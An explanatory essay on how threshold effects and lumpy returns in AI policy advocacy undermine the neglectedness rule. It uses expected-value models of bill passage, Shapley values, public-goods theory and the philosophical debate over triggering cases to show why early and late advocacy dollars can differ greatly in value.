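# Threshold effects and lumpy returns in AI policy advocacy

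## The neglectedness rule and what it assumes about returns

AI policy advocacy aims to change which laws about artificial intelligence a legislature passes or rejects, and how officials apply them. Many of its results are all or nothing. For example, a bill either becomes law or does not, and a candidate loses whether the margin is a hundred votes or a hundred thousand. The level of support or effort at which such an outcome flips is its threshold. Returns are lumpy when they arrive in large pieces, out of proportion to the effort behind them.

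Lumpiness matters to anyone deciding where to put money or a career. Donors worried about very large-scale harm from AI can fund technical research on making AI systems safe, or catastrophic-risk governance, meaning work on laws, standards and institutions that would prevent such harm. Many of them start from the rule of thumb that, other things equal, they should favour the field that receives less money. The rule works well where each extra dollar in a field does a little less good than the one before it, but advocacy probably doesn't behave that way.

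### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

The rule is one part of a framework for comparing problems by the good that an extra dollar or an extra person would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, published by an organisation that gives career advice, breaks that quantity into three factors:

- Scale: how much good would it do to solve the whole problem?
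- Tractability (80,000 Hours prefers the word solvability): if the resources going to the problem doubled, what fraction of it would they solve?
- Neglectedness: how few resources already go to the problem?

Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shares and percentages cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. A field's neglectedness is 1 divided by its resources, since one more dollar raises a $1 million budget by a millionth and a $1 billion budget by a billionth.

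Holden Karnofsky developed the first version of the ITN (importance, tractability and neglectedness) framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt developed the quantitative version in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*.

Donors like the framework because the good done per dollar is very hard to estimate directly, while researchers can at least roughly count spending. Spending often differs so much between causes that rough estimates are enough to act on. By 80,000 Hours' figures, about $300 billion a year goes to global health and under $100 million to tackling factory farming, a more than thousandfold difference.

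Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has distributed more than $4 billion. Its *Cause Selection* says that, all else equal, the funder prefers causes that receive less attention from others, particularly other major philanthropists. Writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving gives the example of Strep A, which causes nearly as many deaths as HIV/AIDS but gets around 100 times less money for vaccine research. He adds that the funder has come to weigh importance and neglectedness more heavily than tractability, because the periods when a problem is tractable begin and end without much warning.

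Neglect alone does not make a problem worth funding. Ageing accounts for almost two thirds of global ill health, and few institutes work on its causes. But many scientists think those causes are very hard to treat, which 80,000 Hours, in its guide, counts as a major reason against working on ageing now. 80,000 Hours also warns that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons, a point that critics of the rule have taken much further.

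### Marginal and average returns

The framework concerns the marginal return, which is the extra good done by the next unit of money or work. The average return is the total good done divided by all the units spent. The two can differ greatly. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, so its average return is excellent. But governments and several large foundations already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor may find few good opportunities left.

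80,000 Hours attributes the pattern to people taking the best opportunities first, which leaves harder ones for those who come later. Plotting total good against total resources then gives a concave curve, which keeps rising but flattens as marginal returns fall. A convex curve steepens as marginal returns rise. For example, half a bridge carries no traffic, so the money that completes it does more visible good than the money that started it. Many projects follow an S-curve, which is convex at first and concave later.

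Where the returns curve is concave, how little funding a field has received is a useful guide to what the next dollar will do. On a convex stretch, less funding means a lower marginal return, so favouring neglected fields is a mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks diminishing returns are the norm for whole problem areas and are most likely logarithmic. It says increasing returns might hold at very small scales and are more likely inside single organisations.

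### The logarithmic formula

"Logarithmically" has an exact meaning here. Let *R* be the resources going to a problem and *S* the good that solving all of it would do. Suppose that the share of the problem solved is *T* × ln(*R*), where ln is the natural logarithm and *T* is a constant that stands for tractability. The total value of the work is then

*V*(*R*) = *S* × *T* × ln(*R*)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve, that is, its derivative with respect to *R*. The derivative of ln(*R*) is 1/*R*, so

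d*V*/d*R* = *S* × *T* / *R*

Halving *R* doubles the value of the next dollar. Since 1/*R* is neglectedness, the marginal return is scale times tractability times neglectedness, the same product as before.

Doubling *R* adds *T* × ln(2), or about 0.69 × *T*, to the share of the problem solved, whether the field starts from $1 million or $1 billion. If a doubling would solve a further 10% of the problem, *T* is about 0.14.

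The neglectedness ratio compares two fields by dividing the resources of one by those of the other.

Field A receives $200 million, four times as much as field B, which receives $50 million. If *S* and *T* are the same for both, the next dollar does four times as much good in B.

In both fields, the next million dollars does much less good than the average million already spent. If we count *R* in millions of dollars and set *S* × *T* at 100 units of good, the next million does about 2 units of good in B and 0.5 in A, while the average million already spent did about 7.8 in B and 2.6 in A. A donor who judged either field by its record would expect far too much from a new gift.

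The formula fails at both ends of the curve because the value of the next dollar grows without limit as *R* shrinks towards zero, and the share solved passes 100% if *R* grows large enough. Multiplying the three factors together gives the right answer for a curve of any shape, provided that the donor estimates tractability afresh at each field's present size. Using the same *T* for a small field and a large one assumes a logarithmic curve. Donors often do this because they lack better information, and the neglectedness ratio then decides the comparison.

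### Why returns might be logarithmic

The best-known argument for the logarithm is in *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). It applies to areas that contain many separate problems, such as research fields or lobbying for a range of related policy changes. Each problem has a difficulty (the work needed to solve it) and a benefit.

Suppose an area has ten problems that cost about $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, and that solving the hard ones is on average no more beneficial than solving the easy ones. If people start with the easiest, the first ten solutions cost $10 million in total, the next ten cost $100 million and the last ten cost $1 billion. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds about the same benefit. This is a logarithmic curve, so each doubling of spending also adds about as much benefit as any other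 doubling.

People do not always start with the easiest problem, so Cotton-Barratt also considered a perfectly informed field, which would take problems in order of benefit per unit of resources, and a wholly ignorant one, which would work on everything at once. Both give roughly logarithmic returns over a middle range, though ignorance changes the curve slightly. One spreadsheet model had 100 problems of equal benefit, each 5% harder than the last. If returns were exactly logarithmic, the marginal return after 1,000 units of resources would be a fifth of what it was after 200. Working on all the problems in parallel gave about a quarter.

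The argument works only if difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude and benefits are broadly comparable in size. Cotton-Barratt sets aside the case in which one success is much larger than the next biggest, because returns would jump around that success, and warns that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. The supporting data come from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in unit costs as an industry produces more), quality of life and the history of research. None come from lobbying, although the law is supposed to cover it. For advocacy, then, the logarithm is a reasonable first guess for someone who knows nothing about how the particular goal works, but we do know something about how legislatures work.

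### What advocates do, and for whom

Advocates try to shape AI policy in four main ways, by drafting bills, lobbying, running public campaigns and spending on elections. Companies and nonprofits both write bill text. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Lobbyists press legislators and officials directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO. Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying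 as AI labs talk antitrust*.

Public campaigns try to influence voters, and through them their representatives. On the industry side, the nonprofit Build American AI had about $50 million in August 2026 and planned paid advertising in favour of data centres, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). Safety groups rely more on letters and petitions. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, urged Senate leaders to adopt binding federal standards and mandatory independent audits, and to leave strong state laws alone.

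Election money flows mostly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to the tracker cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future, the larger network, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so the safety side has industry money too. The two camps are closer than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails and differ most over whether a federal standard should displace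 state law.

### The puzzle

The formula fits this kind of work poorly. On a logarithmic curve, the first dollar a field receives is the most valuable. But a bill in the US House of Representatives needs 218 votes to pass if all 435 members vote. A campaign that raises support from zero to 100 votes, or from 100 to 217, does not change the law. The 218th vote passes the bill in the House, and any further votes are surplus. Seen this way, the early and late dollars both buy almost nothing.

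A donor who compares a $200 million research field with a $50 million governance field cannot conclude from the ratio alone that the next governance dollar will do four times as much good as the next research dollar. If governance funding is far below what it takes to pass any useful bill, the next dollar may do nothing. If a bill is one vote short of passing, the dollar could do far more than four times as much good.

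Berger's own example of early money having a large effect shows how awkward this is. In 2015 the funder that became Coefficient Giving began supporting the movement to loosen American zoning laws, which was then very small. One grant let a volunteer, Brian Hanlon, organise full time. He later founded California YIMBY, which helped to pass SB 79, a state law that legalised multifamily housing near frequent public transport. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article presents this as evidence that early investments in a young field can bring surprisingly large returns. It is, but much of the return came all at once, when the legislature passed the bill.

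Part of the answer may be that a field includes many bills. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, each with its own threshold, and many small jumps at different points can add up to something close to a smooth curve. By Cotton-Barratt's argument, the formula would then work for lobbying. It would not work if one of those bills matters far more than all the others, and people who work on catastrophic risk often hope for such a bill.

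## What makes returns to advocacy step-shaped

A single bill has the simplest kind of lumpy return. Let *x* be the total effort behind it, *T* the threshold and *B* the good that the law would do. The return is then

*V*(*x*) = 0 if *x* < *T*, and *V*(*x*) = *B* if *x* ≥ *T*

Returns to advocacy are step-shaped when effort produces no benefit until the total reaches a threshold *T*, and a fixed benefit *B* from then on. The unit of effort that brings the total to *T* has a marginal return of *B*, and every other unit has a marginal return of zero. The average return is zero below the threshold, jumps to *B*/*T* there, and then declines as the same benefit is divided over more effort. If we count effort in votes, a House bill fits this definition exactly, with *T* equal to 218 when all members vote.

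Returns can be lumpy without forming a single step. The benefit may arrive in several pieces of different sizes, as it would if Congress passed a proposal's audit rules one year and its liability rules three years later. In *Slices and Lumps*, Fennell (2019) lists election wins among the outcomes that depend on reaching a critical threshold. She also says that passing a new law has lumpy fixed costs, so both the benefit and part of the cost of a law can come in large pieces. She explains that lumps matter less in bulk, which should also hold for a donor whose grants cover many AI bills.

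### Four patterns that resemble a step

Early effort may achieve little under any of the following patterns, so an advocate partway through a campaign can easily mistake one of them for a step.

| Pattern | What further effort brings | Policy example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed start-up cost | Nothing until the cost is covered, then a steady return | A new group spends a year hiring and registering; after that, each extra analyst briefs about as many legislators as the last |
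| S-curve | Rising returns, then falling ones, with no jump | Voters miss the first advertisements for a bill, notice the repeats, and learn nothing new from later ones |
| Tipping point | Past a certain level, change spreads by itself | Once enough states require AI audits, companies comply everywhere and the other states follow without a campaign |
| Ordinary increasing returns | Each unit brings somewhat more than the last | Each expert who signs an open letter makes the next signature easier to get |

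The difference matters most to a funder deciding whether to continue. Suppose a campaign spends $10 million before it achieves anything. If the $10 million was a start-up cost, the eleventh and twelfth millions each bring a full return, but if it was the threshold of a step, they bring nothing and would do more good elsewhere.

A tipping point also has a threshold, but crossing it changes what other people want to do, so they follow of their own accord. By contrast, the 218th vote in the House passes a bill without persuading a 219th member to support it. Increasing returns is the broadest of these ideas. It covers the lower half of an S-curve, where each unit of effort achieves more than the last. A step is the extreme case, where one unit produces the whole increase.

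### Judging a campaign by its record

Donors rarely know which of these patterns they face, and often they fall back on past results. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that this habit fails when benefits are lumpy. Their target is the way charity evaluators in the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, have compared programmes against global poverty. The argument runs as follows:

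1. Donors should give where the next dollar will do the most good.
2. Evaluators estimate this from a programme's record. They divide total benefit by total cost or, with better data, the latest rise in benefit by the latest rise in cost. They then expect the next dollar to do about as well.
3. The record is a reliable guide only if benefits vary continuously with scale, so that a slightly larger budget cannot produce a hugely larger benefit.
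4. Handing out bednets meets this condition, because one more net does about as much good as the last. Changing an oppressive custom or a political institution often does not.
5. Evaluators who trust the record will therefore rate a programme below its threshold as a poor use of money, however much good it would do on reaching the threshold.

Côté and Steuwer call the method in step 2 "myopic marginalism". They show how it fails using the example of a farmer, Mnemosyne, who wants to clear a lump of hardened magma from her land. It is too heavy for one person, but she and her wife Scathach are just able to move it together. Mnemosyne, arriving first, has a marginal product of zero, and Scathach, arriving second, has a marginal product of one lump moved, even though she is no better a worker. If Mnemosyne had a field full of lumps and judged all workers by the first worker's marginal product,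 she would never hire anyone.

Côté and Steuwer's main real-world case is a harmful custom that people follow because everyone else does. Where men refuse to marry women who have not undergone genital mutilation, a family that abandons the practice alone harms its daughter's prospects, although every family would be better off if all of them stopped. In a two-person version, each person gets a payoff of 4 if both abandon the custom and −1 if both keep it, while someone who abandons it alone gets −3. In a larger community, abandoning the custom becomes the better choice for everybody once some number *n* of people have defected. Persuading each of the first *n* − 1 people does harm on balance, since they bear the penalty and the custom survives, but persuading the *n*th person ends it. Their historical example is Chinese footbinding, which lasted a thousand years and ended within a generation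 once a large enough minority had given it up.

The custom has a tipping point and a vote in Congress has a clear threshold, but past results are misleading in both cases. The argument doesn't require the sharp jump in its third premise. On a smooth but steep S-curve, past returns would be a fair guide to the return on the next dollar but a very bad guide to the return on the next $20 million.

An evaluator could answer that donors should still prefer programmes with good evidence behind them. Côté and Steuwer reply that if a test almost never detects one kind of success, a negative result is no evidence that the success is absent. They accept that a cautious donor may avoid uncertain programmes, but deny that reason requires it. If all donors did so every year, they add, health and income would get the money while justice and liberty were underfunded. They conclude that donors may support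 either kind of programme. This only helps a little in choosing between AI research and AI governance, because it leaves open which is better.

### The Shapley value

In principle there is a better method than the record, and Côté and Steuwer take it from game theory. The Shapley value is a party's average marginal contribution over all the orders in which the parties could have joined. For the two farmers there are only two orders:

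| Order of arrival | Mnemosyne adds | Scathach adds |
|---|---|---|
| Mnemosyne, then Scathach | 0 | 1 |
| Scathach, then Mnemosyne | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | ½ | ½ |

Each farmer gets half the credit, which fits, since neither could have moved the lump alone. The same calculation works for a House vote. If all 435 members are willing to vote for a bill, each member casts the deciding 218th vote in 1 of every 435 possible orders, so each one's Shapley value is 1/435 of the bill's worth.

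The calculation is easy here because we know what every possible group could achieve. Côté and Steuwer think that donors to political and social change almost never know this. A donor cannot tell in advance how many defectors will end a custom, only that the number lies between one and the whole population. There are few comparable historical cases, and only China practised footbinding. Local conditions may also shift the threshold, and people disagree about which past cases are similar enough to count. Côté and Steuwer write that changing a custom is "lumpy all the way down". The returns to a water treatment plant are easier to predict, because engineers can estimate the fixed cost of building it and each day of operation then yields about the same amount of clean water.

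Legislation falls in between. The rules fix the number of votes a bill needs, but nobody publishes the number of meetings, advertisements or dollars that will win those votes.

Even a correct Shapley value would not settle where the next dollar should go. Identical parties get equal shares whatever the threshold, so the 435 members would each get 1/435 of the credit whether the bill needed 218 votes or 290. The Shapley value also averages over situations that a donor can often tell apart. If it takes both Scathach and Mnemosyne to lift a stone, each has a Shapley value of half the lift. But Mnemosyne's help is worth the whole lift if Scathach is already at the stone, and nothing if Scathach is away. The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit afterwards, but the donor wants to know how far the effort already made is from the threshold.

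### Lumpy public goods

The idea that some goods come only in large pieces belongs to the study of public goods and is much older than the debate about charities. Public goods are those that nobody in a group can be kept from enjoying once they exist, and a law on AI safety is one in this sense. Hardin (1976), in *Group provision of step goods*, observed that groups which supply such goods in discrete steps face different problems from those that supply them in any quantity. Michael Taylor and Hugh Ward (1982) gave lumpy goods their usual definition, as goods like bridges and rail lines that people can usefully provide "only in more or less massive 'lumps'". They extended the idea to natural resources such as lakes and fisheries, which people can exploit without much damage up to a critical level, beyond which the resource's value collapses.

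In *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision* (1986), Hovi builds on earlier work and treats lumpiness as a matter of degree. He also points out that an individual's contribution is either pivotal or does nothing for the group's goal. This can make giving more attractive, because someone who will enjoy only a small part of the benefit may still gain by giving if the whole project depends on their contribution.

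Palfrey and Rosenthal model an exact step in *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods*. Each person can make one fixed contribution, and the group gets the good only if enough people contribute. One stable outcome is that exactly the necessary number do. If a campaign needs five equal gifts and five donors give, the campaign fails if any of them withdraws, and a sixth gift would be wasted. It is also stable for nobody to give, since one gift alone achieves nothing. Five willing donors can therefore leave a good campaign unfunded because each is waiting for the others.

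In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) asked how the shape of the production function, the relation between contributions and results, affects whether people act. The function is decelerating where it is concave and accelerating where it is convex. They treat both types as special cases of the S-curve, with the decelerating curve having almost no slow start and the accelerating curve having a very long one.

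Their simplest example is calling city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call makes the chance of a repair 0.4, the second raises it to 0.7, the third to 0.8, and by the sixth it is 0.9. In a poor area with little political influence, the chance is 0.01 after 20 calls, 0.1 after 40 and 0.9 after 60. There, a call in the third batch of 20 raises the chance on average about 80 times as much as a call in the first. Someone who favoured the street with the fewest calls would do well in the middle-class area and badly in the poor one.

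An accelerating curve also discourages people from starting. Oliver and colleagues imagine 1,000 homeowners who will together lose $20 million if the local school closes, and who can certainly save it by spending $100,000 on a lawyer. One of them, Jones, stands to lose $30,000 and could give $10,000. On a steeply accelerating curve, that gift alone raises the chance of success by 0.0156, which is worth $468 to Jones and leaves a net loss of $9,532. But if the gift led others to give the remaining $90,000, Jones would gain $20,000. The homeowners can get the same result by agreeing that everyone pays or everyone gets their money back. Jones would need more than $641,026 at stake for the gift to make sense without such a pact, but only more than $10,000 with one.

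Oliver and colleagues expect most groups facing an accelerating curve to do nothing, and the few that get going to snowball. The phrase "critical mass" has come to suggest that every kind of collective action has a threshold. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell object that thresholds occur only in the accelerating phase, where the first contributors cover the start-up costs and draw others in. On a decelerating curve, the first contributors supply the good and everyone else can benefit without contributing. They insist that nobody can predict how a group will behave without first specifying the kind of action it faces.

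### An unknown threshold is not a step to the donor

The most serious objection to treating advocacy as step-shaped is that its expected return can be smooth even when the outcome is all-or-nothing. The school in Oliver and colleagues' example either closes or stays open, yet their curves are smooth because they plot the probability of saving it. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, accepts that a law either passes or does not, and that some particular unit of effort takes it over the line. But advocates usually do not know where the line is, so they have to act on the expected return, which is the value of the law multiplied by the amount their effort adds to its probability of passing.

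Broi's example is a donation to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. More money might have made no difference because she would have won or lost anyway, or a small part of it might have been enough to win. Broi argues that donors, who could not tell which was true, should have expected one gift to raise her chances slightly and several gifts to raise them roughly in proportion, or by somewhat less. He thinks it may be reasonable to assume that each further unit of effort adds less to the probability than the one before. If so, the expected return is concave, and the rule of favouring neglected work still holds for a single bill.

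The first part of the objection is right, and it applies to almost every campaign, since even with a published vote count, advocates are uncertain how much it will take to win votes. The second part is only an assumption, and Broi words it as one. The poor area's calls to city hall also raise the probability of success gradually, and that probability rises faster and faster for the first 60 calls. Uncertainty replaces the step with a curve, but that curve can show either rising or diminishing returns. Broi worries that effective altruists would overlook a campaign with rising returns if one existed, because they look for the easiest gains first.

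The objection also doesn't justify the method that Côté and Steuwer criticize. A campaign that has raised a bill's chances from 5% to 40% produces no benefits until the bill passes, so an evaluator who looked only at benefits so far would miss the change. The donor needs an estimate of the probability of passage with and without the next gift. Two donors who agree on a law's value can still disagree about that gift because they expect the threshold to be in different places.

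## Expected value when nobody knows where the threshold lies

A donor who cannot say how much effort a bill needs can usually say which amounts are more likely than others, and that is enough to estimate what the next gift is worth. Let *F*(*x*) be the passage probability after effort *x*, meaning the chance, judged before the vote, that the bill becomes law. If the law would do an amount of good *B*, the expected return is

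*E*(*x*) = *B* × *F*(*x*)

The marginal return is the slope of this curve:

d*E*/d*x* = *B* × *F*′(*x*)

Here *F*′(*x*) is the slope of *F*, or the passage probability that each extra unit of effort adds.

The bill passes if the effort behind it reaches the threshold *T*. *F*(*x*) is therefore the probability that *T* is *x* or less, and its slope at *x* reflects how likely *T* is to lie just beyond *x*. Suppose a donor is sure that $100 million would pass a bill and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere up to that amount. Each million then adds one percentage point to the probability of passage. If the law is worth $500 million, each million has an expected return of $5 million. Expected value therefore rises in a straight line with spending up to $100 million, even though the bill will either pass or fail.

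Uncertainty about the threshold spreads the value of crossing it over more dollars without adding to that value, because the probability of passage can rise by at most 100 percentage points in total. This makes the best-placed dollar less valuable and badly placed dollars more valuable.

The shape of the smooth curve depends on where the donor thinks the threshold is:

| Donor's belief about the threshold | Expected return | Points added by the next million |
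|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere between $0 and $100 million | Straight line | 1 throughout |
| Equally likely in each doubling between $1 million and $64 million | Logarithmic | 9.7 at $2 million; 0.7 at $32 million |
| Bell curve centred on $50 million, standard deviation $10 million | S-curve | 0.05 at $20 million; 4.0 at $50 million; 0.5 at $70 million |

The second row is the logarithmic curve behind the neglectedness rule. Cotton-Barratt derived it for a field with many problems, but it also describes the expected returns from funding a single bill when the donor has no idea whether the bill needs $1 million or $64 million. That donor's first dollars are the most valuable.

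A donor who knows more is likely to be in the third row. Legislators state positions, sign on as co-sponsors and tell lobbyists what they want, so after a few months an advocate can usually say roughly how far away a majority is. If the remaining uncertainty is bell-shaped, marginal returns rise until the bill is as likely to pass as to fail, and fall afterwards. Broi's suggestion that each further unit of effort adds less to the probability than the one before is then true only of bills that are already more likely to pass than fail.

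### A bill that needs 60 votes

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the US Senate. Suppose that advocates expect *m* votes for one of them, and that the final count follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) around *m* with a standard deviation of 3. The count will then be within three votes of *m* about two times in three. Suppose also that each million dollars raises *m* by one vote. The passage probability is

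*F* = Φ((*m* − 60) / 3)

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls less than *z* standard deviations above its mean.

At *m* = 57, the bill is one standard deviation short, so its chance of passing is Φ(−1) = 15.87%. Another million raises *m* to 58, which is two thirds of a standard deviation short, and the chance of passing rises by 9.4 percentage points to Φ(−0.667) = 25.25%. The table repeats this calculation for other starting points and amounts of uncertainty.

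| Expected votes *m* | Points added by the next million, standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 3 | Standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | under 0.001 | 0.09 | 2.5 |
| 57 | 2.1 | 9.4 | 3.9 |
| 59.5 | 38.3 | 13.2 | 4.0 |
| 66 | under 0.001 | 1.3 | 3.2 |

With a standard deviation of 1, the step is almost intact. A million dollars adds 38 percentage points if it raises the expected count from 59.5 to 60.5, and next to nothing if the expected count is ten votes below the threshold or six above it. With a standard deviation of 3, the best million in the table adds over 140 times as much as the worst. With a standard deviation of 10, it adds only 1.6 times as much, so the step has nearly disappeared and the returns are close to a straight line.

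The steepest slope is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation, or 13.3 points per vote for a standard deviation of 3. If persuading each of the last few senators costs $2 million, every figure in the 59.5 row roughly halves.

We can turn the points into a minimum value for the law. With a standard deviation of 3, a million dollars is worth giving at *m* = 57 if the law does more than about $11 million of good. At *m* = 66 the law must be worth about $77 million, and at *m* = 50 about $1.1 billion. With a standard deviation of 10, the figure at *m* = 50 is only $39 million. Two donors who agree on the law's value and its expected number of votes can therefore disagree about whether a long-shot bill is worth funding, because one of them is more confident about the count.

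The average return also depends on the size of the gift. At *m* = 50 with a standard deviation of 3, the first million adds 0.09 points, but $10 million adds 50, an average of 5 points per million. A donor who judged the campaign by its first million would underrate it more than fiftyfold, a mistake that Côté and Steuwer call myopic marginalism. With a standard deviation of 10, the first million adds 2.5 points and $10 million adds 34, or 3.4 per million, so the first million is a fair guide to the rest.

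The realistic standard deviation depends on how far along the bill is. A few days before a vote, party whips have asked most members how they will vote, and 3 may be too high. For a bill that has just reached a committee, 10 may be too low, since nobody knows what the final text will say or what else will be in the package. Early spending usually raises the chance of success by a small but fairly steady amount, while late spending raises it either a lot or almost not at all.

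### Is the chance of being pivotal one in *n*?

Philosophers have debated the same calculation for decades, usually with the example of buying chicken. In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) asks why a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, should refuse to buy a factory-farmed chicken if one purchase seems to change nothing. Kagan answers that purchases from shops are what he calls triggering cases, in which most acts have no effect but some act sets off a large one.

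Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. A shopper who knows nothing about the day's sales has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and an order means 25 more chickens suffer. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25, or one chicken. The shopper does not need to know the size of the crate, because with any triggering number *T* the chance is 1/*T* and the effect is *T* chickens.

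If this worked for legislation, donors could skip most of the work of estimating *F*. They could divide the value of a law by the cost of passing it and use the result as the expected return on each dollar. This is the straight-line case in the first row of the earlier table, where every unit of effort is equally likely to be the one that crosses the threshold and the marginal return equals the average.

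Kagan then points out that if customers buy exactly 25 chickens in a day, all 25 shoppers make a difference, not just the last, because the butcher would not have placed the order if any of them had stayed away. If they buy 67, none of them makes a difference, since the butcher would have ordered two crates anyway. Similarly, if all members of the House vote and a bill passes with exactly 218 votes, every supporter is pivotal, meaning the bill would have failed without that member. If it passes with 219, none is. Likewise, when a campaign only just succeeds, every donor made the difference, regardless of who gave last.

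Kagan also allows an exception. If a shopper learns from a reliable source that the butcher orders in multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today, the shopper knows that a 67th purchase will have no effect. Kagan treats such information as rare, which is reasonable for shopping, but lobbyists collect comparable information about politics for a living.

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, builds a general objection on this point. His example is Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If sales ever exceed 18,000, Richard will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase should cause about one more shirt to be printed on average, since it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering 5,000 extra shirts. But the chance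 of selling exactly 18,001 shirts is far below 1 in 5,000, because sales have never come near that level. Budolfson concludes that the chance of triggering an effect depends partly on how many people are involved, but much more on the expected distance to the tipping point.

By a rough calculation, if Richard's sales follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500, one purchase causes an expected increase of about 0.00000006 of a shirt. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a freak month, perhaps after a celebrity wears one of the shirts, when sales could be anything from 10,000 to 30,000. The expected effect then rises to about 0.0025 of a shirt. That is 1/400 of Kagan's figure but about 40,000 times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the freak month.

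Long-shot bills have the same problem. At *m* = 50, raising the standard deviation from 3 to 10 raises the estimate from 0.09 points to 2.5, and a donor is unlikely to have good evidence about which standard deviation is right. Most of the value of giving to such a bill comes from unusual events, such as an accident or a change of party leadership, that the ordinary vote count leaves out.

### What voters know about the margin

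Voting is the best-studied case. *On the probability of being decisive* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, describes an influential model by Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky that treats voters as weighted coin flips. The chance of casting the decisive vote falls slowly as the electorate grows but very fast as one candidate's expected lead grows. In a simple coin-flip model of an even race, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 400 with 100,000 voters and about 1 in 800 with 400,000. But if each of the 100,000 voters has a 50.5% chance of choosing the leader, the chance of a tie drops to 1 in 59,000, and at 51% it drops to about 1 in 190 billion.

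These tiny numbers depend on knowing the weight of the coin exactly, but nobody knows a candidate's true support to within half a point. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, argues that voting to change the outcome is rational if electing the better candidate brings an average social benefit at least twice the cost of voting and the chance of casting the decisive vote is high enough. *Ethical Theory Spring 2022*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, gives the required chance as at least 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of citizens. It also summarises Barnett's assumptions that, in a reasonably close race, the underdog wins at least one time in ten and the losing side has at least a 5% chance of taking 45% to 50% of the vote.

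Figures like these lead to 1/*N*. Among *N* voters, the band from 45% to 50% contains *N*/20 possible totals. If a 5% probability is spread evenly over them, each total has a probability of 0.05 ÷ (*N*/20), which is 1/*N*. Kagan's equal share therefore holds for elections, but only because forecasts are wide enough to leave real doubt about the winner. Budolfson accepts that voters may lack reliable information about the margin, but he thinks buyers in large markets have it, because investigation shows that supply chains reliably contain slack.

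Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies to Budolfson that slack in a supply chain moves the thresholds further apart without removing them. A shopper becomes less likely to trigger an order, but the order usually becomes larger to match. Hedden adds that the expected effect would fall close to zero only if the shopper knew where the new thresholds lie, not just that slack exists.

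Hedden then explains that as people learn more about the thresholds and about what others will do, the expected effect of their own act usually falls, because most acts make no difference. It rises for someone who turns out to be right at a threshold. In the butcher's shop, 24 out of 25 well-informed shoppers would learn that their purchase has no effect and one would learn that it means 25 more chickens, so the average is still one chicken per shopper.

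This is good news for advocates because they can choose which bill to work on. A whip count does not lower the average value of their work, and they can use it to find the bills where their work is most valuable. Budolfson is right about the bill ten votes short in a well-counted chamber, where a million dollars adds 0.09 points, compared with 10 points for an equal share of the ten votes needed. At 59.5 votes, the same million adds more than an equal share.

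### When the outcome depends on other donors

The value of a gift also depends on what other people will give. At *m* = 50 with a standard deviation of 3, a million dollars adds 0.09 points if nobody else contributes. If nine other donors have each committed a million, a tenth million adds 13.1 points. A donor who considers only the present vote count will refuse, and the other nine may refuse for the same reason.

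Freiman (2025) uses this problem in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* to argue that individuals should usually choose charities with a direct effect over campaigns for political change. Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while a town builds a fence around it. One more volunteer on the fence would make no real difference, because there will be either too few builders even with that person's help or enough without it. The same volunteer would save several children by working as a lifeguard.

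The example leaves out the chance that the fence will be exactly one builder short. In a real campaign that chance is *F*′(*x*), and whether it justifies a gift depends on its size and the benefits being compared. If a lifeguard would certainly save three children and the fence would save 300, working on the fence is the better choice once the chance of being the missing builder exceeds 1%. Freiman agrees that donors should contribute to a reform when the total is close enough to the threshold.

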